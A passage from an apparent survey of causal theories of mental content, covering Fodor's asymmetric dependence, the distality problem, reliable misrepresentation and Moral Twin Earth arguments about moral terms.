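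Boghossian tests Fodor's reply more directly. He assumes that both H₂O and XYZ can cause a person's symbol for water, and he sets the history clause aside. Suppose that a small change to the tissue in her nostrils would make XYZ smell foul, so that she could detect it everywhere. She might still confuse water with other clear liquids, and making water equally easy to detect might take extensive changes to her and her surroundings.

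| World to reach | Physical change needed to detect the liquid | Change in how she intends to use the symbol |
|---|---|---|
| only H₂O causes the symbol | large | none |
| only XYZ causes the symbol | small | small |

In her actual language of thought, the symbol means water. The theory gives this result only if the world in the first row is the nearer one. Fodor assumed that detecting either liquid would take the same amount of change, so the intention would decide which world is nearer. Boghossian sees no reason to believe this. If we count only physical differences, the second world may well be nearer, and the theory then gives the wrong content. We could give changes of intention extra weight, but intentions have contents, so this would break the naturalistic ban. Boghossian concludes that the condition is either false or not naturalistic.

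A defender could restore the history clause, which would exclude XYZ on a planet that has none, but not where both liquids occur and XYZ is a rare impurity. Fodor could also insist that dependence between laws is basic and deny that distances between worlds explain it. But he used those distances to answer Block, and without them his theory gives no way to tell which of two links depends on the other.

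### Putnam on soldiers and pressure cookers

Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, doubts that the counterfactuals have the truth values Fodor needs. He discusses words, but most of what he says applies equally to mental symbols. Pictures of cats, for example, make people say "cat". If pictures stopped having this effect, it might be because most people no longer knew what cats looked like. Cats would then stop causing "cat" too, and the dependence would be symmetric. Putnam thinks Fodor could answer that the law is only that cats *sometimes* cause "cat", which would remain true as long as a few biologists could recognise cats. The sight of an apple might also sometimes make a person say "cat", but Fodor could deny that this is a law, and Putnam grants this for the sake of argument.

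The word "soldier" is a harder case for Fodor. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to say "soldier", and we would expect this to continue as long as the word keeps its meaning. The nearest world in which pretenders don't cause the word is therefore probably one where "soldier" means something else, and in that world real soldiers don't cause it either. Fodor could appeal to a world where people always detect the pretence, but they would need extraordinary abilities to do so. The fox case is different because people can learn to recognise foxes, whereas pretenders can improve their disguises as others get better at detecting them.

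Putnam also explains in general why such counterfactuals cause trouble. When someone says that a lump of sugar would have dissolved if she had put it in her coffee, we accept this, even though the laws of physics allow a freak case in which it stays whole. We ignore that case because it is too far-fetched to bear on what she meant. In Putnam's view, a counterfactual is true when its consequent follows in all the situations we can reasonably think the speaker had in mind. The truth of Fodor's counterfactuals would then depend on interpreting a speaker, and his theory would presuppose what it has to explain.

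He makes a similar point about causes. When a pressure cooker with a stuck valve explodes, people say the valve caused the explosion and don't mention the absence of holes in the rest of the vessel, though an engineer would count this as a contributory cause. Which cause people mention depends on what interests them, and being interested in something already means having a thought about it.

Fodor cannot avoid this by counting every contributory cause. The past behaviour of English speakers contributes to every present use of "cat", and without it there would be no such word for cats to cause. But if cats did not cause "cat", the word would probably have another meaning, and past speakers would still have contributed to its use. The link between cats and "cat" therefore depends asymmetrically on the link between past speakers' behaviour and "cat", so the theory implies that "cat" means the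 past behaviour of English speakers.

Fodor argues in defence that geologists also rely on causes and counterfactuals, and they are describing rocks, not minds. Putnam replies that human interests affect how we describe rocks too. If that is true, it counts against every attempt to describe the world without presupposing minds, and Fodor's theory is no worse off than geology. The argument about past speakers is more specific, because it shows that the result depends on which causes the theorist includes at the start.

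Another of Putnam's examples affects only how widely the theory applies. Suppose someone introduces the word "superbillionaire" for anyone with at least a hundred billion dollars. There are five or six such people, but they hide how rich they are, and neither they nor their bankers ever use the word. No superbillionaire has ever caused anyone to say "superbillionaire", yet the word applies to them. Fodor could exempt words that have definitions. Putnam objects that we have to interpret a language before we know which of its words have definitions, which would defeat Fodor's plan to settle the meaning of each simple symbol separately. But if a defined mental symbol has simpler symbols as its parts, we might be able to tell this from its physical structure before interpreting it.

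### Worlds in which only one thing causes the symbol

Boghossian, who compared Fodor's theory with Stampe's, also argues that Fodor's theory needs a world in which only one kind of thing causes the symbol. Suppose that only dogs and foxes could cause "X" in some nearby worlds, and only dogs and wolves could in the others. These facts would equally support two contents: *dog*, because dogs are a cause in all of these worlds, and the contrived *dog-and-fox or dog-and-wolf*. Excluding the contrived content requires a world where dogs are the only cause.

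A world where only magpies could cause a person's magpie symbol is hard to find because, given suitable background beliefs, almost anything can cause almost any thought. Boghossian's example is the thought that a magpie is present. A person in Australia may see a currawong, another bird, and think it is a magpie because she believes that Australia has no currawongs. Or she may believe whatever the Pope says, and the Pope may have said that this bird is a magpie. For only magpies to be able to cause her symbol, she would have to lack every belief that could connect it with something else, and the list of such beliefs is endless. Boghossian finds it incredible that any description in purely physical terms could guarantee that she lacks them all.

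He adds that nobody could recognise such a situation even if it existed. To check that the person has none of the troublesome beliefs, we would need to work out what she believes from physical facts, which is what the theory is supposed to make possible. Even a complete theory of content would not be enough, since the list of troublesome beliefs has no end.

A defender can reply that the theory requires only that a world in which only magpies cause the symbol exist and be near enough. Nobody has to find it, just as a substance can be water before anyone is able to test for it. This answers the point about recognition, but it doesn't show that "near enough" means anything here. A person with no beliefs that could lead her from another bird to the thought of a magpie would have very few beliefs, and would be very different from anyone we know. Fodor has to compare her world with one in which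 only currawongs cause the symbol, which would be just as strange. He also cannot easily deny that beliefs work in this way, because he relies on the same claim to argue that symbols do not mean sensory patterns.

### Applying the condition to a complete causal model

Some of these objections would matter less if neuroscientists had a complete causal model of a brain and its surroundings, from which they could calculate the effects of any change. They could then determine whether a lump of sugar would dissolve under specified conditions without asking what a speaker had in mind. If they wanted only correct labels, they could also set aside whether the dependence explains meaning or results from it. The other objections would still affect the labels.

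| Objection | If it succeeds, the condition | What the scientists would still need |
|---|---|---|
| electrodes and drugs | seldom applies, and sometimes gives a wrong label | a list of the causes that count |
| jadeite and nephrite | gives no label | a rule for ties |
| traces of ABC in water | gives a disjunctive label or none | a record of how often each liquid was the cause |
| XYZ that is easy to smell | gives a wrong label | a measure of the size of changes |
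| allergic reactions | gives a label to something that is not a symbol | a test for being a symbol |
| hidden superbillionaires | gives no label | a way to identify complex symbols |

Only a wrong label refutes Fodor's claim that his condition is sufficient. The missing labels limit the condition's scope, but the limit is severe if electrodes alone disqualify most symbols. The scientists' most serious problem is that the label depends on which change is the smallest, and they can't work that out from their model. They could use it only to predict what would happen if the person forgot about dogs, if every dog became disfigured or if her sense of smell improved.

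The scientists would also face the problem Mariano raised, since a dog affects many variables in the brain at once, including some that govern attention or fear. They might therefore leave "X" unlabeled because a surgeon once stimulated it, and apply the label *dog* to a variable that only quickens the person's pulse.

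## Why a symbol means the object and not the sensory pattern

A dog affects the symbol "X" only through a chain of other causes: reflected light, a pattern on the retina and activity in the early visual areas. The distality problem is to explain why "X" means *dog* and not one of these nearer causes.

The distality problem is to explain why a frog's cells represent anything out in the pond at all. This differs from the question of which label fits what they represent, which might be a fly, food or a small dark moving thing. Those labels all describe the same object in the pond, and Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, calls the choice among them the "vertical" problem. Solving the distality problem matters for explaining behaviour. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out, someone who sees a chair across the room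 may walk over and sit on it, which she would not do if she represented only the light reaching her eyes.

### Why the nearest cause covaries best

Suppose that dogs affect "X" only through the retinal pattern. Then, by a theorem of information theory known as the *data-processing inequality*,

I(dog; "X") ≤ I(retinal pattern; "X"),

where I is average mutual information. The occurrence of "X" is evidence about the dog only because it is evidence about the pattern, so it cannot reveal more about the dog than about the pattern. In the earlier example, "X" occurred for every dog and every fox in dim light. If both animals produce the same doggy pattern, and this pattern always causes "X", then "X" shares 0.53 bits with the pattern and only 0.39 with dogs. Early visual activity does at least as well as the retina, for the same reason. A rule that looks for the strongest covariation therefore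 tends to choose the last link before "X", and most of the rules that Roche and Sober tested failed on distality.

The inequality applies only if the intermediate link lies on every route that connects dogs with "X". If dogs also cause "X" by barking, the link must include the ears as well as the eyes. Dogs and "X" may also be connected by a route that does not run through the dog's effects. If a neighbour brings her dog round every Tuesday, and Tuesdays make the person think of dogs, then "X" and dogs covary partly because both depend on the day of the week.

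The inequality applies to the retinal pattern as a variable with many possible values, not to each pattern separately. Suppose dogs and dim-light foxes produce ten different patterns, depending on angle and distance, and each pattern occurs in 1.2% of moments and always causes "X". Any one pattern shares only 0.04 bits with "X", far less than dogs do, but the condition that one of the ten is present shares the full 0.53 bits. The serious rival to *dog* as the meaning of "X" is therefore a long disjunction of sensory patterns, and most solutions to the distality problem look for a reason to reject it.

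### Artiga and Sebastián's criticism

Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that recent statistical theories, including those of Usher, Eliasmith and Rupert, systematically assign contents that are too close to the brain. Their example is the fusiform face area, a brain region that most researchers think represents faces. A network there that fires strongly when a face is present will normally depend even more strongly on neurons in the thalamus, earlier in the visual pathway, that are active whenever a face is in view. These theories would then imply that the network represents activity in another part of the brain. Even if we excluded brain states, they might still imply that it represents *face-looking thing*, or the features by which people detect such things.

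Artiga and Sebastián doubt that a symbol for faces must correlate better with faces than with things that look like them, as a defender might insist, because an animal can be wrong more often than it is right. The dronefly is a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee, so predators avoid it. Suppose that a predator's brain state occurs for 60% of the bees and 60% of the droneflies it meets, and that droneflies make up 60% of these insects. Most occurrences of the state are then false if it means *bee*. Bees might even evolve to look less like typical bees, and droneflies would then produce the state more reliably than bees do. But the predator avoids these insects because bees sting, and it would be odd if killing some bees changed what its brain state means.

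Rupert's restriction to natural kinds does not obviously help. If photons or certain states of neurons count as natural kinds, they remain candidates for what the symbol means, and if they don't, the theory cannot explain how people think about them. Eliasmith instead excludes anything whose connection with the symbol is part of the brain's own computations. This rule still allows light and other intermediate links outside the head as candidates. It also excludes too much, since some brain states represent other states of the brain or body. And if computations are operations on representations, as many philosophers think, we need to know what represents what before we can apply the rule.

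Artiga and Sebastián suggest that functions might help, but add that information may then play no important role. If symbols correlate best with their nearest causes but usually represent distant ones, it is unclear how correlation could explain content. This may be too pessimistic, because on Shea's account a symbol's weaker correlation with dogs can fix its content if that correlation is the one that explains the animal's success.

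### One pathway, many pathways

Fodor's condition does not compare correlations, so the data-processing inequality does not apply to it directly. But the condition also favors the sensory pattern over the object when the object causes the symbol through only one pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an unrealistically simple case in which dogs cause "X" only through a single visual pattern. If the pattern stopped causing "X", dogs would stop causing it too. If dogs stopped causing "X" because they had come to look different, the pattern would still cause it. The link from dogs to "X" therefore depends on the link from the pattern to "X", but not the reverse, so "X" means the pattern.

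Real dogs cause "X" through many looks, sounds and smells. If one of these patterns stopped causing "X", dogs would still cause it through the others, so the link from dogs to "X" does not depend on any particular pattern. But if every dog came to look, sound and smell different, the old patterns would still cause "X", so their links to "X" do not depend on the dog link either. Since neither kind of link depends on the other, the asymmetric-dependence condition does not assign "X" a meaning.

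Fodor could object that the nearest world in which dogs don't cause "X" is one where a single person has forgotten about dogs, since that is a much smaller change than altering all dogs. In that world, none of the sensory patterns would cause "X" either. On this test, each single pattern's link to "X" depends on the dog link and not the reverse, as the theory requires. The disjunction of all the patterns is harder to exclude. Dogs cause "X" only through one of the patterns, so if the disjunction stopped causing "X", dogs would stop too.

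Fodor replied that this disjunction is open-ended. A muddy print on the carpet, a rattling lead or a neighbour's complaint can make someone with suitable beliefs think that a dog is there, and nobody could complete the list. He held that an open-ended disjunction cannot enter into a law. Since his condition concerns only laws, the disjunction is not a candidate for the content of "X".

Fodor gave two reasons for denying that his theory leads to sensory contents, and Adams and Aizawa (1997) challenged his reasoning in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*. His appeal to open-endedness does seem weak. A person has a finite number of sensory receptors, so at any moment a definite, though enormous, set of receptor states would cause "X", her symbol for dogs. The set is open-ended only because she may later learn new signs of dogs, and Fodor cannot easily rely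 on later learning, since he requires the dependence to hold at a single time. He could say instead that laws do not connect such miscellaneous properties with anything. But if that ruled out every disjunction, it would rule out dog-or-fox too, and asymmetric dependence would hardly be needed.

### Dretske's bacteria

In a 1986 paper Dretske also appealed to an open-ended set of patterns, but he allowed it to grow over time. He began with organisms that cannot learn, some ocean-dwelling bacteria that need water with little oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the surrounding magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the Earth's field points downwards as well as north, so by swimming along it the bacteria reach the low-oxygen sediment on the sea floor. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may follow its field upwards and die.

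It is tempting to call this a mistake, but that depends on what the magnets represent. A northern bacterium in the southern hemisphere, where swimming north leads upwards, separates two of the candidates:

| What the magnets represent | A bar magnet leads the bacterium up | In the southern hemisphere, it swims north and up |
|---|---|---|
| direction of the local field | correct | correct |
| direction of magnetic north | mistaken | correct |
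| direction of oxygen-poor water | mistaken | mistaken |

The magnets helped earlier bacteria reach safe water, but only by responding to the local field, so we can describe their function either as guiding bacteria to safe water or as responding to the field. Dretske concluded that an organism with only one way of detecting something has no clear capacity to misrepresent it.

Suppose the bacteria could also detect dim light, and that the magnets and the light sensors produced the same internal state. This state could not represent just the local field or just dim light, because either would produce it equally well. Both signs lead to oxygen-poor water, so the state might represent that, but it might instead represent *local field or dim light*.

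Dretske proposed that a state represents an object rather than a sensory pattern only if the system can learn new signs of that object. Garson imagines a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight and sound, and can also learn to detect them by smell. The list of sensory patterns that produce its snake state may therefore change as the rat learns. If the state's content stays the same throughout, that content cannot be the list, and *snake* seems the obvious alternative.

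The requirement seems too strong, since it implies that innate perceptual states in animals that cannot learn new signs never represent distant objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske appears to have dropped it as a general requirement in 1988, which left the contents of innate states unexplained. Someone could also say that the rat's state always represents the current list, and that its content changes as the list grows. Garson replies that content should follow function. The mechanism that all these rats share has the function of responding to whatever patterns a rat's learning recruits, not to one particular list. This rules out each particular list as the content, but the content could still be *a pattern that learning has recruited*, which is a sensory pattern and not a snake. To exclude that content too, Garson could add that recruiting new patterns was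 useful only because they came from snakes.

### Means and ends

Neander makes a similar point without requiring an animal to learn. A toad's visual system responds to worms by responding to worm-shaped patterns on the retina, so natural selection favoured both responses. But it favoured responding to the patterns because this was a means of responding to worms, and not the reverse. Neander therefore takes the content to be the more distant cause, in this case certain visible features of the worm. This would also rule out a disjunction of retinal patterns as the content, since responding to any of them was only a means of responding to worms.

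A theory that explains why a symbol doesn't mean the sensory pattern must also avoid assigning it a content that is too distant. Garson recounts an imaginary case from the philosopher Peter Schulte, in which insects turn red whenever they eat potassium. Toads need potassium and have evolved to snap at red insects. Responding to redness was a means of responding to potassium, so Neander's rule seems to imply that the toad's visual state represents potassium, although Neander wanted such states to represent only visible features. Garson thinks this case belongs with the vertical problem, because redness and potassium are both properties of the insect, but Neander still needs a way to choose between them.

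### Perceptual constancy

Schulte's own solution relies on *perceptual constancy*, the ability to keep responding in the same way to a property of an object while the sensory stimulation varies. White paper looks white in sunshine and in a dim room, although it reflects very different amounts of light. Schulte's main example is again the toad, whose worm-detecting cells respond to an object 1 cm high both at about 29 cm, where its retinal image is 2° high, and at less than 2 cm, where the image is 32° high. The retinal pattern varies across the normal cases in which the cells fire, but the object is present in all of them. Schulte holds that a sensory state represents a distant object only if a constancy mechanism produces that state.

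This still allows the content to be a disjunction of retinal patterns, so Schulte adds that the content must be the most natural of the state's normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive. If several causes are equally natural, the content is the most immediate one. For the red insects, that is redness rather than potassium.

Garson objects that the naturalness condition is ad hoc, and that constancy is just one way of producing the same state from many sensory inputs. Dretske had already given the same argument for the more general view, which also covers a state that sight, hearing and touch can each produce. "X" is presumably a state of this kind, so even if Schulte is right about vision, his theory doesn't directly establish what "X" means. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022), Schulte replies that these criticisms fail, and criticises the alternative based on Dretske.

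In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar raises a more serious difficulty by considering how a constancy mechanism works. In the example, two adjacent surfaces fill the field of view. A is white and reflects all the light that falls on it, while B is grey and reflects half. A simple visual system assumes that the lighting is even and that the region sending the most light to the eye is white.

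| Light falling on A and B | Light reaching the eye from A | Light reaching the eye from B | Surface that looks white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on both | 6 | 3 | A |
| 3 on both | 3 | 1.5 | A |
| 3 on A, 9 on B | 3 | 4.5 | B |

The system achieves constancy in the first two rows, because A looks white even though the light from it has halved. But whenever a surface looks white to this system, the light from it is the brightest in the scene. The state that makes the surface look white might therefore represent *brightest region* instead of *white surface*. That state would then be correct in the third row, and there would be no illusion.

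Actual visual systems are more complicated, but they too have to work from sensory input. If a constancy mechanism's output depends only on its input, it produces a given output exactly when the input has some particular property, however complicated. So constancy can't make a symbol covary better with the object than with every property of the sensory pattern. Schulte's naturalness condition may exclude the very complicated properties, but being the brightest region is a simple property that involves no disjunction.

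Balthazar also notes that a capacity for constancy supports Schulte's account only if the creature's ancestors used it. If they had always lived in the same light, one sensory pattern might have been present on every occasion that mattered for natural selection. That pattern would then have been as much a normal cause as the object.

### What the magnets represent

The theories disagree about Dretske's bacteria:

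| Theory | What the magnets represent |
|---|---|
| highest average mutual information | the local field |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | the local field, if the magnets count as symbols |
| Dretske in 1986 | nothing definite |
| Neander | probably magnetic north |
| Schulte | nothing, since no constancy mechanism is involved |
| Shea | nothing, if only one kind of input guides the bacteria |
| Millikan | oxygen-poor water |

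Magnetic north is the natural answer for Neander because the Earth's field turns the magnets, by way of the local field, while the water's oxygen level does not affect them. Shea's answer follows from the requirement that an organism achieve a result in response to a range of inputs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet it.

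Millikan asks what the bacterium needs to benefit from the direction of its magnets. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* points out that the magnets move the bacterium away from oxygen-rich water, and that indicating north would not in itself help it. The same reasoning solves the distality problem for innate states with only one pathway. Retinal images do not feed frogs or endanger rabbits, so the frog's food signal and the rabbit's alarm do not represent retinal images.

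But Millikan's theory may assign a content too far removed from what the creature responds to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Paul Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the kimu, which were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory the state represents the absence of snorf, although a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would join a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag there. On Neander's theory the state represents *red*, which is the more natural answer.

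Millikan accepts the result but replies that a state need not represent what causes it. A tortoise cannot see that a plant is nutritious, but its perception of the plant may still represent food. If that is right, a symbol may represent something that is never among its causes, and no way of narrowing down those causes would identify what it represents.

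## Concepts that nothing in the world causes

Nutrition keeps tortoises alive, even if their eyes never respond to it. People also think about numbers, unicorns and what they ought to do, and it is harder to see how any of these could have affected a brain.

### Numbers and logic

Addition, a rule that takes 2 and 3 to 5, does not reflect light or make a noise, and neither does negation, which turns truths into falsehoods and falsehoods into truths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists typically concede that such things cause nothing, and offer only a sufficient condition for content. On this view, a symbol for addition does not get its content from its causes, as a symbol for dogs does, but in some other way.

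The other way might be conceptual role semantics, which Fodor gave up for concepts such as *dog*. On this view, a symbol means *and* if people who accept P and accept Q are disposed to accept "P and Q", and people who accept "P and Q" are disposed to accept each part. This approach has better prospects in logic, because a few inferences seem enough to define "and", while nobody can say which beliefs about dogs define *dog*. But people also make mistakes in reasoning. Someone who adds long columns of figures will sometimes forget to carry a one, so her symbol follows a rule that differs slightly from addition. A defender therefore faces the disjunction problem again, and has to explain why the symbol means addition and the slips are errors.

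Theories that rely on natural selection can at least allow for such slips. Werner (2020), in *Getting a Moral Thing into a Thought*, points out that a state's function can involve something that causes nothing. If the ability to add helped our ancestors survive, then someone who forgets to carry fails to do what the ability is for. But selection could hardly have distinguished addition from a rule that differs from it only for numbers larger than any our ancestors dealt with.

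### Unicorns and the planet Vulcan

If unicorns existed, they would be animals and would cause thoughts just as horses do. Exempting thoughts about unicorns from a causal theory only because none happen to exist therefore looks ad hoc.

Fodor's 1987 version avoided this exemption by appealing to a law under which unicorns would cause the symbol. But laws relate properties, and some empty concepts are concepts of individuals, such as Vulcan, a planet that nineteenth-century astronomers believed orbited closer to the Sun than Mercury and disturbed Mercury's path. No law connects a symbol with one particular planet, real or not. Even for unicorns, the law seems to play no role, because paintings and stories actually cause the symbol. Fodor would have to say that they do so only because unicorns would, although people learned the concept from the paintings and stories.

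A better answer is that these symbols have parts. A symbol for unicorns might combine symbols for a horse, a horn and the relation of having, each of which has ordinary causes. "Vulcan" might similarly mean the planet that disturbs Mercury from inside its orbit. This fits the fact that people learn about unicorns and Vulcan from descriptions. The answer would not work for an empty concept that has no parts, and some philosophers think colour concepts are both empty and without parts.

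### Making the same mistake every time

A ripe tomato looks covered in a simple quality, redness. Physicists find only a tendency to reflect some wavelengths of light more than others, and some philosophers conclude that nothing has colours of the kind we seem to see. If they are right, our colour experiences are always false, yet the same tomato looks red every time. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, calls this *reliable misrepresentation*. She compares it to an admissions test that gives a student the same score each time without measuring what it should.

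This differs from mistaking a fox for a dog at dusk, which is an occasional error by someone who usually identifies dogs correctly. A person whose symbol reliably misrepresents a property never applies it correctly. Mendelovici argues that a theory of content should leave open the possibility that colours are unreal, and that the main causal theories and those that rely on natural selection cannot do so. She does not try to show that colours are unreal.

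Her argument depends on the fact that a consistent mistake can be as useful as the truth. A driver whose car always looks red to her can find it in a car park whether or not it is red. Similarly, our ancestors could have found ripe fruit by its apparent colour. The experience helped them because it occurred in response to a certain kind of reflectance, so a theory that relies on selection implies that the experience represents that reflectance and is usually true. Such a theory could count the experience as false only if our surroundings had changed, for example if things had once been coloured and had since lost their colours. Even then, selection would eventually give the experience a new content.

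Fodor's theory has a similar difficulty. For the symbol "red" to mean redness, reflectances would have to cause it only because redness does. But if nothing is red, redness causes nothing in the actual world, and reflectances still cause "red". Fodor could reply that a law connects redness with "red" even though nothing is red. Mendelovici finds it implausible that the link between reflectances and "red" depends on this law, since that link is at least as strong as the one between horses and "horse". Redness might not cause "red" even if it existed, because our visual system evolved to respond to reflectances.

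Mendelovici also objects that these theories make it too easy to prove that colours exist. For a theory that relies on selection, the proof would go roughly as follows:

1. People have experiences that represent redness.
2. These experiences occur in the kind of conditions in which they helped our ancestors.
3. According to the theory, if experiences that represent a property occur in such conditions, something has had that property.
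4. Therefore something is, or was, red.

Someone could establish the first two steps without examining a single tomato.

Artiga (2014), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, defends theories that rely on selection. These theories allow for frequent false alarms, like those of the rabbits, and for an individual that is wrong all its life, as a toad might be if it grew up in a laboratory eating only pellets. They rule out a symbol that represents one property when selection favoured it because of another. Artiga does not see this as an objection, since ruling it out just restates the theory.

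Artiga also accepts the argument about redness. He thinks scientists often reason from an animal's innate responses to what once existed. For example, some doubt that people have an innate fear of spiders, because only about 0.1% of the 35,000 kinds of spider are poisonous. According to Artiga, both sides of this debate assume that if the fear is innate, there must once have been enough poisonous spiders to explain it. He adds that whether the first two steps of the redness argument are true is a hard empirical question, which nobody can settle by introspection. If scientists found that colour experiences had never tracked anything, he would conclude that these experiences represent nothing and so cannot be false.

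Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, replies that a consequence can be unacceptable even if it follows directly from a theory. She argues that the debate about spiders assumes only that an innate fear must have been useful, not that it was accurate. This distinction matters little for spiders, since a fear of poisonous ones is not much use where there are none, but it matters a good deal for colours. Artiga's last suggestion also has an odd result. If colour experiences represented nothing, people would have no concept of colour, so they could not think that nothing is coloured, even if that were true.

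Her best reply is that philosophers who worry about the disjunction problem assume they know, before they have a theory, that "horse" means *horse* and not *horse-or-cow-on-a-dark-night*. They therefore cannot reject the same kind of evidence about what "red" means, whether it comes from introspection or from the inferences people make.

But this evidence can be hard to interpret. In Mendelovici's example, people use how heavy a dictionary feels to recognise it in the dark, and some wrongly infer that it would be just as hard to lift on the Moon. She suggests that the feeling represents heaviness as belonging to the dictionary itself, when it tracks a relation between the dictionary and the Earth. But the feeling might instead represent this relation, and people might falsely believe that the relation is the same everywhere. When they learn about the Moon, they say that the dictionary would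 be lighter there, not that it was never heavy. This favours the second explanation, at least for the ordinary concept of heaviness, though the feeling itself might still misrepresent.

Mendelovici's argument requires only that such mistakes be possible. Rubner (2023) argues that some of our perceptions actually do go wrong in this consistent way, which makes it harder to analyse what perceptions represent.

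### What regulates the use of "good"

Mendelovici's other example is morality. If nothing is right or wrong, people who think that murder is wrong make the same mistake each time. Other philosophers hold that moral properties exist but cause nothing, and Werner points out that no causal theory could then explain how anyone thinks about them. A causal theorist who wants moral thoughts to be true must therefore hold that moral properties have effects.

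The American philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a causal account of moral terms in 1988. Boyd, a moral realist, holds that moral statements are true or false largely independently of our opinions. According to *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* (Hambly 2024), his theory is that a term refers to a property if our interactions with that property tend, over time, to make our beliefs truer of it. Boyd suggests that "good" refers to a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life. If a society isolates its old people, for instance, their misery may eventually change what others call good. The cluster is then said to *causally regulate* the use of the word.

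*Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) describes a simpler causal theory, on which "right" refers to whatever property people first called right, provided that each later speaker intended to use the word as the previous one did. Hambly objects that, on this theory, the first speakers could not have been wrong about what was right. On Boyd's version, they could have been wrong, and people with quite different moral views can be talking about the same thing.

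Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons challenged Boyd with a moral version of Putnam's Twin Earth. The people of *Moral Twin Earth* speak a language that sounds exactly like English. They use "right" to judge actions, usually do what they call right, and feel guilty when they do not. But a different property regulates their word. For example, "right" might be regulated on Earth by how much happiness an action produces, and on Moral Twin Earth by whether the action respects each person as an end and not merely as a means.

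Suppose the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a man off a bridge into its path. A visitor from Earth says this would be right, and a Twin Earthling says it would not. Boyd's theory seems to imply that both statements are true, since the two speakers use "right" to refer to different properties. Horgan and Timmons think the speakers clearly disagree. But most people have the intuition that if an Earthling says a glass contains no water, and a Twin Earthling says it does because it contains XYZ, they are not contradicting each other.

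Causal theorists have several replies. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell suggest that the two speakers disagree about which concept to use. David Merli suggests that they have conflicting attitudes or plans. J. L. Dowell questions whether the intuition is good evidence. On Dowell's view, a competent speaker can use "right" to communicate and coordinate with others without knowing what would give a word in an imaginary language the same meaning. These replies have some force, because people do argue about words and plans, and few of us have practice translating such languages.

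### The same problem within one person

Two later arguments do not depend on disagreement. Sinhababu, in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, imagines an astronaut who wakes in an alien hospital after a crash. A nurse describes the man on the bridge, and the astronaut says that pushing him would be wrong. She then tells the astronaut that he comes from a planet where total happiness regulates moral concepts, and that the crash has probably scrambled his moral judgement. Boyd's theory seems to imply that pushing the man is right, but Sinhababu thinks the nurse's news does not settle the question.

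If the nurse had said that XYZ regulated the astronaut's word "water", the astronaut would accept that water is XYZ. Readers who think that pushing the man is right can instead imagine that the astronaut comes from a planet where "right" is regulated so that it applies to killing strangers. Sinhababu also considers a future in which racism and sexism become the strongest influences on moral concepts across all of history. If such influences fix what "right" refers to, racism and sexism would be right.

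A causal theorist could say that the astronaut's reluctance shows only what he is inclined to believe. But this would not explain why he is less reluctant about water. A likely explanation is that people intend "water" to apply to whatever stuff the samples around them are made of, and have no similar intention for "right". If so, causes fix what a word refers to only when speakers intend them to, and a naturalistic theory cannot take these intentions for granted.

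Hambly's argument compares two thoughts of one person, Simon, who moves from Earth to a planet where a different property regulates "ought". Simon picks up the local concept without realising it. He thinks that James, a neighbour there, did what he ought to do. He remembers that John, back on Earth, also did what he ought to do, and concludes that both men have done what they ought to do at least once. On a causal theory, "ought" has a different content in each premise, so the inference is fallacious. Hambly finds it much more plausible that Simon has reasoned correctly.

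Simon would probably notice that his new neighbours apply "ought" differently. But people on Earth also apply it differently from one another, and do not usually conclude that they have different concepts. Hambly's argument seems weaker than Sinhababu's, because a committed causal theorist might accept that Simon has equivocated, just as someone who moved between Earth and Putnam's Twin Earth might equivocate about water.

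### Replies that would cover both versions

A proposal by the philosopher David Lewis would answer both kinds of argument. Lewis proposed that some properties are better candidates for reference than others because they mark real similarities between things. If one such property is close to what both communities call right, both words might refer to it, and Simon's two thoughts might then have the same content.

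Hambly doubts that any suitable property stands out in this way. On Lewis's view, a property is a better candidate if it has a shorter definition in terms of fundamental physics, but a physical definition of the property of producing the most happiness might be infinitely long. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson favour properties that appear in credible theoretical disciplines, perhaps because they explain things. Injustice might explain why a society becomes unstable, for example. Hambly, following Michael Rubin, replies that justice could be one property on Earth and another on Moral Twin Earth, and injustice would explain instability equally well on both.

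Sayre-McCord (1997), in *Good on Twin Earth*, holds that moral terms refer to the *normatively significant* kinds that regulate our moral beliefs, and that we discover what these kinds are through moral argument. He points out that people do not defer to scientists about what is good. His view resembles Rupert's restriction to natural kinds, except that ethics rather than science identifies the kinds. The view may be right, but a labelling procedure based on it would need the correct moral theory as an input.

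A moral concept might instead get its content from its role in deciding what to do. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood holds that a rational person who judges that she ought to do something also intends to do it, and that this role determines what "ought" refers to. Werner responds with the case of Anya, who has a symbol with the same link to her intentions. She applies it to whatever would cause rabbits the most pain, and she may even regard this as true by definition. Werner thinks her symbol surely does not refer to what she ought to do. One could answer that Anya has the ordinary concept and appalling beliefs, which is how we tend to see disagreements with Moral Twin Earth. Even so, Werner is right about the more general point that a link between judging and intending does not explain what would make the judgement true.

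### Evaluative terms in a utility function

Suppose a person's utility function gives a large positive weight to v3, a variable that carries her concept of fairness. Neuroscientists find that v3 is high when everyone gets an equal share, but that it depends more strongly on whether her family approves of the outcome. A rule based on the strongest covariation would label v3 *what her family approves of*. A helper who relied on this label might persuade the family to approve of an unequal division. The person could admit that her family influences her judgement and still deny that fairness is whatever her family approves of. A rule like Boyd's, which applies to a whole community over a long period, would be less sensitive to one family's opinions but would still give the wrong label if prejudice had shaped the community's judgements for centuries.

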